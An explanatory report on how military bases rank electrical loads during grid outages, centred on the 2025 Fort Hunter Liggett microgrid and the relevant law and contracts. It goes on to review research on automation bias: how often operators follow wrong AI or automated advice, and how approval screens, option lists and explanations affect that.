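PG&E's supply to Fort Hunter Liggett became unreliable on 13 January 2025. According to Microgrid Knowledge's *US Army’s Fort Hunter Liggett Microgrid Answers the Call to Duty* (2025), the base's microgrid then disconnected from the grid automatically and powered the critical facilities. U.S. Army Garrison Fort Hunter Liggett's *Jan 2025 Power Disruption Updates* (2025), a log that staff wrote as events unfolded, gives a different account. On 16 January only a third of the base had power, not counting some critical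 buildings on generators. The base disconnected from PG&E on 17 January and used solar power by day. It disconnected again on 20 January for a planned test of the microgrid, and the test turned into a real emergency when PG&E's equipment failed during it. The log is probably the better evidence, and the garrison's later slides also date the start of full microgrid operation to 20 January.

The microgrid started from a blackout and supplied critical facilities that night. It could connect and shed programmed loads automatically, but the staff chose to switch loads by hand and leave some of the automation on for protection. Amy Phillips of the garrison's public affairs office called this a "hybrid mode".

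The garrison commander, Colonel Stephen Trotter, decided what the microgrid should power. On 21 and 22 January the staff turned his intent into a schedule, part of which looked like this:

| Rank | Load | Hours with power |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Headquarters | Always |
| 1B | Network node and entry gate | Always |
| 2A | Dining facility | 5 a.m. to 7 p.m. |
| 2B | Child development centre | 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. |
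| 3 | One barracks | 5 p.m. to 8 a.m. |
| 5 | Two other barracks | 5 to 8 a.m. and 7 to 11 p.m., or less if power was short |
| 8 | Recreation centre | 5 to 9 p.m. |

The hours matter as much as the ranks, because the base was short of energy over the whole day. The slides give average loads without a unit, but they are probably in kilowatts. If so, the listed loads totalled only a few hundred kilowatts at any moment, far below the battery's 2.5 MW, but used about 3.7 to 4.6 MWh over 24 hours, even without the two lower-ranked barracks. That is most of a full battery, and cloudy weather limited recharging. An optimiser that did not plan ahead could have kept every building on at noon and run out of charge before dawn.

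On 21 January the garrison told soldiers in the two barracks that under the schedule they would lose power from about 11 p.m. to 5 a.m., on a night when it expected temperatures in the 30s Fahrenheit. Three days later it added a soldiers' laundry to the critical facilities.

Trotter also made decisions that no load-shedding program could have made. He authorised residents of some housing to leave at the Army's expense, and when the weather threatened the microgrid's supply, he let PG&E install two large diesel generators, which took over on 27 January. Phillips (2025) reports in *Army Strong through two week-long power disruption* that staff from the garrison and its tenants met in an emergency operations centre and decided each day where soldiers could train, eat and shower.

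Backup generators failed at the headquarters, the dining facility and the network node on 21 and 22 January. Unified Facilities Criteria requires a microgrid that loses its network to fall back on individual buildings' dedicated generators, so a fault in the microgrid could have cut off some of the highest-ranked loads. *The 463rd Engineer Battalion Powers Emergency Response at Fort Hunter Liggett* (Nowak, 2025) reports that electricians and mechanics later flew in from other units, and that one three-soldier team repaired dozens of generators in a week.

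The gymnasium was ranked 99, at the bottom of the schedule. The staff noted that they "can't turn it off if we wanted to", and a new utility manager was still researching its circuit. The gymnasium may therefore have had power for the same hours as the headquarters.

### What the law treats as critical

Two sections of federal law require the military to plan for its energy needs, but neither ranks a base's buildings by priority for power. Section 2911 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Energy policy of the Department of Defense*, lets the Secretary of Defense require an energy resilience master plan for an installation. It also requires the department to report the size of its critical energy load.

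Section 2920 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires that, by the end of fiscal year 2030, all the energy load an installation's critical missions need be available at least 99.9% of the time. That allows about 8 hours and 46 minutes without power per year. The standard can rise to 99.9999% for the most critical missions, which allows about 32 seconds. The Department of Defense's *Metrics and Standards for Assessment of Energy Resilience* (2021) adopted the 2030 requirement as policy.

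A critical mission here is one critical to the "strategic national defense mission". The definition excludes military housing, recreation facilities, shops and privately owned facilities. At the hypothetical base, the command centre would probably count, but the housing would not, nor would the data centre if its tenant owns it. The hospital's status is uncertain because hospitals are in neither the statute's examples nor its exclusions.

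A program designed only to meet the 99.9% target could therefore give the hospital no priority. The target is a minimum for certain loads, and a commander can still rank other loads highly. Trotter's schedule included a recreation centre and a shop, both outside the statutory definition, because people need to eat, wash and buy fuel during a week-long outage.

The law also provides a way to find mistakes in a list. Each military department must hold "black start exercises" at five or more installations a year through fiscal year 2032. Staff cut off outside power before the backup generators start, then check whether the missions can continue. Air Force guidance from July 2025 called for at least ten hours without power, at a busy time and with limited notice. But the statute lets an exercise leave out housing, shops and recreation facilities, so the exercise may not reveal that nobody can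 switch off power to one of those buildings.

### Where a base stands on the utility's list

Section 2920 binds the Secretary of Defense but not the local utility. According to *Electricity demand is rising* (Dockery, Rickerson and Bazilian, 2026), neither federal nor state rules oblige utilities to put a military base ahead of an ordinary customer when they keep power on or bring it back. Dockery has an interest in the problem because he works for a company that sells energy equipment to the military, but the cases the paper describes are specific.

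Dominion Energy, which serves Naval Station Norfolk in Virginia, puts hospitals, fire and police stations and water treatment plants ahead of ordinary customers when it restores power. Its list doesn't name defence facilities. During the Texas blackouts of February 2021, twelve of the state's fifteen military installations lost power for several days. A week after Typhoon Mawar hit Guam in May 2023, the utility had restored power to about a quarter of the island, and Naval Base Guam expected to wait several weeks.

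California is an exception because its utilities have exempted government agencies essential to national defence from rotating outages since 1980. The exemption applies when supply is short, not when a storm brings down lines, so it would have done little for Fort Hunter Liggett, where the utility's equipment had failed.

A base can also give up grid power so that others can use it. In August 2020 the San Diego utility asked Marine Corps Air Station Miramar to run on its own microgrid, which freed enough electricity for about 2,000 homes. This is sensible if the base has power to spare, but the commander should first decide how much fuel and battery charge to keep for the base's missions.

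Putting every military base above every hospital would be hard to defend, because much of a base's demand is housing and offices. Dockery and colleagues recommend analysing specific sensitive loads within each base. Similarly, a December 2025 amendment in the U.S. Code's *Energy resilience and energy security measures on military installations* requires the Secretary to coordinate with outside grid planners and identify mission-critical loads at or near bases. It doesn't require the utility to serve those loads first.

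### Priority by contract

The Army can get priority for power by contract where the law doesn't provide it. Hawaiian Electric's Schofield Generating Station, a 50 MW plant that opened in 2018, stands on Army land on Oahu. It normally supplies the utility's customers across the island, but in an emergency the Army has first claim on its output for Schofield Barracks, Wheeler Army Airfield and a nearby intelligence site. If the plant can't power every building at the three sites, somebody still has to decide which ones to supply.

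In November 2026 the Army asked companies to propose privately financed power plants, with optional data centres, on nine bases. According to National Law Review, the developer must start supplying power to the host base within one hour of a grid outage and continue for at least 14 days. The Army prefers longer periods, up to 90 days. It will lease out the land without committing to buy electricity, and the developer must find its own customers.

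These terms set when the base gets power and for how long. The published summary includes no clause on whether the base or the data centre loses power first if the plant can't supply both, and no figure for how many megawatts the base can demand. The lease itself may cover both points, and a commander should want to know before anyone signs it. If it doesn't, a plant could supply some power to the base within an hour, meet the terms as summarised, and still leave the command centre short because the developer had promised the rest to a data centre.

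The one-hour allowance is also far too long for the most critical missions. At 99.9999% availability, an hour without power uses up more than a century of permitted downtime, so these missions also need their own batteries or generators.

For the hypothetical base, a useful clause would reserve 7 MW for the command centre, hospital and housing whenever the base is disconnected from the grid. It would name the position with authority to order the data centre to reduce its demand, set a deadline for complying, and bar the developer from promising the same power to another customer.

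### Priority by emergency order

Texas has instead made sure that utilities can disconnect the largest users. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, requires large loads, generally those of 75 MW or more, to have equipment that lets the utility curtail them when the grid operator orders load shedding. The requirement applies to loads that connect after 2025. Each megawatt cut from a data centre is one that the utility doesn't have to cut from another customer. A nearby base may benefit, but the law doesn't put it ahead of other customers. The hypothetical base's own data centre, at 5 MW, is far below the threshold.

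Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order the generation and delivery of electricity in an emergency. Since May 2025 the Department of Energy has used it repeatedly to keep ageing power plants available, starting with the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan. During a winter storm in January 2026, it also allowed grid operators to call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites. These orders increase supply but do not set which customers get power first. They could even disadvantage a data centre that is a tenant on a base, if the grid operator and the base commander both want its backup generators at the same time.

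Section 215A of the same act comes closer to giving the military a right of priority. Once the President has declared a grid security emergency, the Secretary of Energy can order measures to protect or restore the electrical infrastructure serving critical defence facilities. The power covers cyberattacks, physical attacks, electromagnetic pulses and geomagnetic storms, so an ordinary shortage or a snowstorm wouldn't trigger it. The government has designated critical defence facilities, but Dockery and colleagues report that the energy and defence departments still haven't put their planned partnership into operation. A commander who needs priority next winter would do better to get it in writing from the utility or tenant.

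## How often do operators follow automated advice that is wrong?

A commander's priority ranking protects the hospital only if someone refuses the software's advice when it contradicts that ranking. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often operators in energy control rooms or on military bases accept wrong advice from an AI adviser. In laboratory experiments, the share of participants who followed wrong advice ranged from about a fifth to all of them, and most of the participants were students. The study closest to real grid work published results from one person, who didn't trust the tool and often avoided it.

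### Following, missing and not looking

Suppose the automated adviser at the hypothetical base warns that a generator bearing is overheating and recommends disconnecting the base's housing. The bearing is fine, but its sensor has failed, and a separate gauge shows a normal temperature. If the operator disconnects the housing because she didn't check the gauge, or checked it and discounted the reading, she makes an error of commission. If the bearing really is overheating, the adviser gives no warning, and she misses the rising temperature on her own screen, she makes an error of omission.

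Complacency means monitoring the automation too little. An operator who hasn't looked at the gauge for a month may be complacent even if the automated advice was right all month. It is hard to say how much monitoring is enough. The psychologist Neville Moray argued that an operator is complacent only if she checks less often than an ideal monitor would, and an ideal monitor would rarely check equipment that rarely fails.

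Some wrong decisions involve no automation bias. If the gauge and the automated adviser both took their reading from the same failed sensor, the operator had no evidence against the advice. A log that records only that she accepted a bad recommendation doesn't distinguish this case from a commission error, so companies can't use the number of such entries as a measure of automation bias.

In August 2003, FirstEnergy's alarm system failed, and its operators made a well-documented error of omission by taking the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was sound. When a neighbouring utility telephoned about a line that had tripped and reconnected, the FirstEnergy operator had seen no alarm and discounted the report.

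### Eighty students in a simulated cockpit

Much of the later research builds on an experiment with 80 undergraduates. Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes it in detail, and she, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published it in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*

Each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed buttons in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

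Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. (The aided students' response rate is given as 65% in the report's discussion, but the report's average of 2.44 misses in six gives 59%.) Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Of the 39 students in that analysis, nine followed all six wrong instructions and one followed none.

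The students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for those without it, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the results as a warning about modern cockpits. By Skitka's figures, the aid gained students about 11 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and lost them about 6 on the 12 faulty ones. If those rates held, the aid would stop improving the overall score once about one event in five was faulty.

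That calculation counts every mistake equally, which suits a laboratory game better than a power system. Missing a waypoint on a map does less harm than cutting off power to a hospital. The students' only training was also a short practice session, and they had nothing at stake except course credit.

Professionals haven't reliably done better. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues, 25 airline pilots flew a simulator in which a false message warned of an engine fire while the other engine readings stayed normal. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down. About two-thirds of them later remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire, although the simulator had shown none.

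Expertise helped more in a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), but it didn't remove the problem. When an AI suggested the right category, radiologists at every level of experience chose correctly about 80% of the time. When it suggested a wrong one, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

### Why people follow it

Researchers have proposed three main causes, and all of them would apply in a control room.

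Limited attention is the best-supported explanation for why operators miss automation failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers without pilot training do two manual tasks while an automated system monitored the engines. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers noticed about a third of its failures. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they noticed nearly all of them. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research and concluded that complacency arises mainly when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't prevent it. They argued that automation bias depends on attention in much the same way.

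The 1993 experiment also supports learned trust as a cause. When the system's reliability varied during the session, the volunteers noticed about 82% of its failures. People seem to check automation less after it has behaved consistently for a while, as a good advisory system does.

Trust can't be the whole explanation. The students in Skitka's study thought their aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions.

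The third cause is shared responsibility. People often make less effort when someone else is doing the same job, and they may respond to software in the same way. Students who said in a questionnaire after the flights that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to follow more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. That is a strong association, but because the students answered after flying, those who had relied on the aid may just have been describing what they had done.

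Adding a second person didn't help in Skitka's next experiment. It had 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors as the people working alone. Overall they missed 31% of unannounced events and followed 54% of wrong instructions. The second student had multiplication problems to do as well, so the result says more about a busy colleague than about one whose only job is to check. It is still discouraging for a base that plans to have two people approve each action. (Teaching students about the two kinds of error did reduce how often they followed wrong instructions.)

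Skitka also asked whether people look at the contrary evidence and discount it, or never look at it. In one study, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear plant in which the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating. The students could see both readings and knew how reliable each source was, and they showed no general preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the flight experiments had mostly failed to look at the contrary evidence.

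The students did prefer to act. Whichever source called for an emergency shutdown, they chose to shut down in a little over two-thirds of their decisions, and the tendency was stronger when a mistake could release radioactivity. An unnecessary shutdown would usually be safe at a reactor, but unnecessary action might not be safe on an islanded base, where it may mean cutting off power to a building.

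Checking an aid's advice against other displays doesn't always prevent the error either. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss people who opened the displays that contradicted an aid and followed it anyway, apparently without taking in what they saw. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it leads managers to focus on training and new procedures, which don't address all the causes. For example, even a sceptical operator can make the same error if a display makes a normal temperature hard to distinguish from an alarming one.

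### Does more automation make failures worse?

A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared two or more degrees of automation. More automation was correlated with better performance when everything worked (0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and worse performance when the automation broke down (−0.34). It was also correlated with poorer awareness of what the system was doing (−0.29), although that result only just reached statistical significance.

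The trouble was most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. For the base, that is roughly the difference between "the bearing is hot" and "disconnect the housing". If the adviser gives only a diagnosis, the operator has to work out a response herself and may notice a contradiction while doing so.

These results apply only partly to wrong advice. In the breakdown tests, the automation stopped and people had to do its task by hand, so they knew it had failed. Operators get no such warning when a system recommends the wrong breaker with high confidence. The breakdown figure also comes from only nine of the 18 experiments, and their results ranged from slightly better performance with more automation to much worse.

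Jamieson and Skraaning extend their doubts about levels of automation to experiments like these. They think a large plant behaves in ways that its parts don't reveal, so researchers should study real work and draw general conclusions from that. In their 2020 simulator study of nuclear control room operators, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they didn't find the pattern that the laboratory experiments predict. Such studies usually involve few crews, so they could have missed a moderate effect, but their result is a good reason not to apply the 65% from Skitka's students to licensed operators.

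### The evidence from control rooms

Some of the more relevant laboratory work comes from process control. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system, keeping pressures and flows within limits much as a plant operator does. A decision aid diagnosed the faults correctly until, near the end, it gave one wrong diagnosis, which about a fifth of the students followed. That rate is far below the one in the flight experiment, perhaps because these students had more training and could test a diagnosis before acting on it. But the rate is very uncertain, because it comes from only 24 people who each received one wrong diagnosis.

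The study closest to the case of an AI advising grid operators is *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State. It tested ACAT, a program that supported contingency analysis, in which operators work out what would happen if any one piece of equipment failed and how to prevent damage. ACAT used a neural network trained on simulated grid conditions to recommend actions.

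The participant worked in a replica control room on a simulated grid with 118 connection points. After a training session, he solved seven problems, once with ACAT and once without, and repeated three of them without it. He could ignore ACAT's recommendations.

He was slower with ACAT on four of the seven problems. The published times are probably in seconds, in which case the slowest solution took 15 minutes and 18 seconds. The study's manual allowed 15 minutes to correct the more serious low-voltage problems. Part of the delay arose because ACAT identified places by number, whereas operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation. He reported that interpreting ACAT's advice took longer than solving the problem without it.

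He also thought ACAT recommended load shedding too often, and he solved every problem without disconnecting any customers. On five of the seven problems, his average trust in ACAT was about 2 out of 5, compared with 3 or slightly more for the written procedures.

Wenskovitch and colleagues describe this as disuse, meaning that a person rejects what automation can do. It seems partly sound judgement, since operators should refuse to black out customers unnecessarily. But in the second half of one test, the operator was overconfident. He had found a complete solution in the study program, but left out one step when he entered it into the simulated control system because he was sure the rest would be enough. Without that step, the grid stayed outside its limits.

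He needed much smaller changes to the grid with ACAT than without it on one problem that the researchers rated medium and one they rated easy, yet his trust remained low. He had already solved the medium problem without ACAT, so memory may explain that improvement. He used ACAT first on the easy problem, so the tool is a more plausible explanation there.

The study can't show how often operators follow wrong advice. It had one participant and no deliberately wrong recommendations, and ACAT was an early prototype, at level 3 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness. The study was presented mainly as a way to test such tools. It is good evidence that an automated adviser can fail because of how it labels a substation, but very weak evidence about operators in general.

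The evidence on energy operations consists of simulator studies with few operators, process-control experiments with students, and a pilot with one person. A utility that wants to know its own operators' error rate would have to measure it.

### Language models and military decisions

An advisory system built on a language model can produce fluent explanations, which may make its mistakes more convincing. The better experiments so far come from outside the energy sector.

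Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with optional advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received sound advice throughout. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases. The first group scored about 85% on average, and the second about 73%. If the errors lowered scores only in the three affected cases, scores in those cases were around 23 percentage points lower. All the doctors had completed AI training that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

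The researchers used a model that is now old, but its age matters less than it would in a test of the model's ability, because they chose the errors themselves. Although a newer model would make fewer mistakes of its own, this experiment gives no reason to think that doctors would catch more of the remaining ones.

Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. When the model added an explanation, people relied on its answer more, whether the answer was right or wrong. The base AI pilot that Yousef described attached an explanation and a confidence score to every alert. Both could make a wrong alert harder to refuse, even though they seem helpful.

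None of these people worked in a control room. An operator may face a thousand alarms during a disturbance and has less time to think than a doctor with a written case, which should make her rely more on automated advice.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some could then change their answer after receiving advice from an AI or a human analyst. Although the task was military, the participants were members of the public, so evidence on military decision-makers is thinner than it first appears.

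People with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to it. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. If the same held for officers, a short introductory course could make a commander more willing to accept bad advice. Nobody knows whether it does, because officers have training, rank and responsibility that a survey can't reproduce.

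### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the adviser at the base makes 200 recommendations a week and 98% of them are correct. That leaves 4 wrong ones. The operator reviews every recommendation, catches a quarter of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the right ones:

wrong actions carried out = 4 × 0.75 = 3

needless rejections = 196 × 0.05 = 9.8

She therefore rejects about 11 recommendations a week, and only one of those rejections is justified. Of the actions she approves, 98.4% are correct, hardly better than the 98% the adviser achieved alone. She still seems independent-minded to a supervisor who looks at the log, because she rejects more than one recommendation in twenty.

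Her review prevents one wrong action and causes about ten needless rejections. It does more good than harm only if a wrong action is, on average, more than about ten times as harmful as a needless rejection. That is easily true when the advice is to disconnect the hospital. It may not be true for a small change to a generator's setpoint, where a wrong value wastes some fuel and the operator can correct it within minutes.

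If she spends 5 minutes checking each recommendation and 2 deciding, as with the hot bearing, reviewing 200 recommendations takes more than 23 hours a week and catches one error. She is likely to start checking faster, and her catch rate will probably fall.

The catch rate of a quarter is only an assumption. Skitka's students refused about 35% of wrong instructions and Bahner's refused about 80%, so a real operator could do much better or worse. An employer can't work out an operator's catch rate from the acceptance rate. Because most recommendations are right, an operator who checks them very well will accept most of them, and so will one who never reads them.

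### Why a better adviser's errors are harder to catch

An adviser that improves from 98% to 99% correct makes half as many wrong recommendations. That doesn't guarantee fewer wrong actions, since the operator may also catch a smaller share. The catch rates in this table are invented to show the effect:

| Adviser correct | Wrong per week | Operator catches | Wrong actions carried out per week |
|---|---|---|---|
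| 98% | 4 | 75% | 1 |
| 98% | 4 | 25% | 3 |
| 99% | 2 | 25% | 1.5 |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | None | 0.2 |

If the first operator catches 75% of the software's errors before the upgrade but only 25% after it, wrong actions rise from 1 a week to 1.5, even though the software is more accurate. At 99.9% accuracy, the base would have only one wrong action every five weeks even if she caught nothing. A large enough improvement outweighs any loss of vigilance, as long as the rare errors aren't the most harmful ones.

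Her catch rate is likely to fall, partly because engineers tend to find and fix the obvious mistakes first, so the ones that remain look more like good advice. People are also worse at spotting things that rarely appear. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

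A third reason involves no lapse of attention. Suppose the base's separate temperature gauge contradicts 95% of the adviser's wrong recommendations, but also 5% of the right ones because it sometimes drifts. When the gauge and the adviser disagree, the chance that the adviser is wrong depends on how good the adviser is:

| Adviser correct | Chance it is wrong when the gauge disagrees |
|---|---|
| 80% | 83% |
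| 98% | 28% |
| 99.8% | 4% |

The gauge is equally accurate in every row. With the best adviser, an operator who dismisses the gauge will be right 96 times out of 100, so she learns to dismiss it. She will then follow nearly all of the adviser's wrong recommendations, and after one of them causes damage, an investigator will point out that the gauge showed the correct temperature.

Dismissing the gauge can be a mistake even when the adviser is probably right. If a technician can check the bearing in ten minutes, the check is well worth making to avoid a 4% chance of needlessly cutting off the hospital. It may not be worth making if the risk is of cutting off the housing on a mild afternoon.

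### Ignoring good advice

Rejecting correct advice can do serious harm. If the adviser is right about the bearing and the operator refuses to disconnect the housing, the generator trips and the base can no longer power both the command centre and the hospital.

People may reject good automated advice because they have seen the system make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, some of them wrong, were less willing to use it afterwards, even when they had seen it outperform a human. An operator who sees a system recommend a needless disconnection may be slower to trust its later advice. False alarms have a similar effect, and a system tuned to miss nothing will produce many of them.

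Skitka's first experiment gives a rough idea of what an operator loses by ignoring a reliable aid altogether. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, students who had it responded correctly to 94%, and students without it to 82%. The aid was especially useful for the dull, repeated events that make up most of a shift.

Telling operators to be more sceptical, as an employer worried about automation bias might, adds more needless rejections than caught errors. Suppose the operator at the base starts catching half of the wrong recommendations instead of a quarter, but also rejects 20% of the right ones instead of 5%. She now stops 2 errors a week instead of 1, while her needless rejections rise from about 10 a week to 39. To catch more errors without rejecting more good advice, she needs something that helps her tell the two apart, such as a second sensor on the bearing.

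## How can an approval step be made a real decision?

An approval is a real decision only if the operator's answer depends on whether the advice is right. If she accepts 95% of both good and bad recommendations, her approval isn't a real decision, even though she rejects one in twenty. The AI tools designed for grid control rooms are better at offering operators a choice of actions than at giving them independent evidence about whether the advice is right.

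### What the operator sees and confirms

When a power line is about to overload, an operator can sometimes relieve it by changing how the lines connect at a substation. The lines meet on heavy conductors called busbars, and opening the switch between two busbars reroutes power. This is much cheaper than paying generators to change their output, but an operator can't try every combination of switch settings by hand because there are far too many.

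*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, uses software to search possible switching plans. On the evening before, a TenneT operator looks at a table of plans for the next day. It shows the heaviest line loading under each plan in each period, both with all equipment working and after the loss of any one component, and how many substations each plan would change. The table marks high loadings in yellow or red. The default plan keeps all the busbars joined, which operators prefer if it works. The operator picks a promising plan, opens the detailed flows for any hour, checks diagrams of the switches that would change, and then makes her choice. GridOptions only advises, and the operators carry out the plan.

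The software can select 20 to 30 plans for each day. But an operator has to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before she uses it, and the developers expected that a new set every day could overload her. Calculating new plans also took too long. The first deployment therefore uses a fixed shortlist, which the software tests against each new forecast. The developers revise the list perhaps once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. As with preauthorisation, the hardest thinking happens in advance, and in the evening the operator chooses among plans she already knows.

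According to Viebahn and colleagues, fairly simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. They don't report how often operators refused every plan, or whether operators would notice a bad one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), which Viebahn co-wrote, identifies two gaps in the tool, which gives no figures for uncertainty and doesn't let operators enter their own plans to compare with the software's.

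*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier prototype for decisions closer to real time. Its software learned by trial and error in a simulator. When a line is about to exceed its limit, the AI searches for remedies and shows the operator a ranked list in under three seconds. The operator can test each action in a simulation before confirming one, and the system then carries it out. The prototype ran on a simulated grid with 118 substations.

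Fuxjäger and colleagues also tested the AI's switching plans against wrong forecasts. They changed wind output by 10% across the grid, or raised it by 25% in one half and cut it by 25% in the other. More than three-quarters of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a small share made it much worse. If the operator's simulation uses the same wrong forecast as the AI, it won't reveal those bad actions, and she would approve them even after a careful check. A screen that showed the effect of each action under several forecasts would help her more.

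*eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), describes an 11-step process built around a language model. The operator asks a question, and the model combines it with live grid data to draft suggestions that she can't yet see. A digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the real grid, tests the suggestions and passes on only the most viable. She can then add complications, such as a communications failure. Another round of simulation removes options that could cause serious disruption, and she makes the final choice from the rest. The system can't carry out any of the options itself.

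Letting the operator add complications is valuable because she may know something the model doesn't. A drawback of the filtering is that every option she finally sees has passed two rounds of tests, which gives her less reason to doubt it. The 2024 report tested only one small part of this design. The model matched equipment names between two sets of grid data within a minute, a job that usually takes staff several weeks. This result is useful, but it isn't evidence about operators' decisions.

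GridOptions is still the main example of a decision-support tool in real use. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a review, calls it the first of its kind in a grid company's control rooms. The European project AI4REALNET (2026), whose members include TenneT and the French grid operator RTE, was still testing its code in February 2026 and planned to integrate it at RTE in April. The project has since released its grid assistant, AINETUS, as open source, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*. The German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST presented GridCompanion in April 2026, and VDE (2026) describes it as an aid to analysis that doesn't intervene in grid operations.

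Some newer tools carry out several steps by themselves, which makes it less clear what the person is approving. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes software for grid studies that proposes a plan, waits for the user to validate it, and requests validation again when the study enters a new round of actions. That rule is sensible for studies, but for live equipment the operator should also approve the plan again if the readings behind it have changed, because her first approval was based on the earlier readings.

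### Asking for the operator's judgement first

If the operator sees the recommendation before the readings, she may look only for reasons to agree. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to prevent this with 199 people online. Participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Participants relied less on wrong advice under these designs than when they were simply shown the advice with an explanation or a note about uncertainty.

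They didn't eliminate it, and people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy demanding thought also benefited more. Choosing ingredients is very different from running a generator, but a study of airline flight planning had a similar result. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) found that pilots were more likely to accept a poor route when the computer proposed it than when they had to work out alternatives themselves.

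The best evidence against asking people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's comes from a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had some of them record a provisional reading of each X-ray first. Those radiologists agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Committing to an answer may make people defend it, which is a problem if the AI is usually right.

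A small version of the remedy would suit the hypothetical base. Before the recommendation appears, the screen could show the main sensor and the separate gauge side by side and display the question "Is the bearing overheating?", with "can't tell" as one of the answers. Answering would take perhaps one of the operator's 11 spare minutes. She hasn't yet committed to an action, so she has less to defend. During a disturbance with hundreds of alarms, the software should skip the question.

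### Several options instead of one

GridOptions follows "evaluative AI", an approach the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023. The software presents evidence for and against a range of options, so the person has more to do than accept or reject a single recommendation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect this to reduce both excessive and insufficient reliance on AI. That is plausible, but they give no measurements of what TenneT's operators do.

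Several options don't help much if they all depend on the same mistake. If the bearing is fine but its sensor has failed, the adviser might offer to cut power to the housing, cut power to part of the data centre or stop the generator. The operator could compare these carefully and still harm people for no reason. The list should always include waiting, with an estimate of the risk. For example, it could offer "send a technician; decide within ten minutes". GridOptions does something similar by including the plan that keeps all the busbars joined.

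Ranking the options probably weakens the benefit, since a busy operator can treat the top entry as a single recommendation. A table of each option's strengths and weaknesses, without a total score, requires more thought. It also takes longer to read, so it suits next-day planning better than an urgent fault such as an overheating bearing.

### Explanations and confidence figures

Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, expect operators to consider an AI's recommendations when they can see the reasons for them. They may well be right, but reasons can also make bad recommendations more persuasive. Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct,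 and people did no better with them than with only the answer and a confidence figure. Kim and colleagues found the same rise in reliance on wrong answers in their later experiment with a language model.

Experts can also miss an AI's error when an explanation should reveal it. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Their accuracy was 73% without AI, and fell by about 11 percentage points when the advice came from a deliberately biased model. Among clinicians who also saw an image highlighting what the model had relied on, which could be irrelevant to the disease, accuracy still fell by about 9 points. The difference was too small to show that the images had helped.

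Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. In experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the answer much easier to verify. For the base, an explanation such as "vibration and temperature patterns are consistent with bearing wear" sounds knowledgeable but is hard to check. A less impressive one, such as "Main sensor 96°C, separate gauge 61°C", gives the operator a reason to stop because the two readings disagree.

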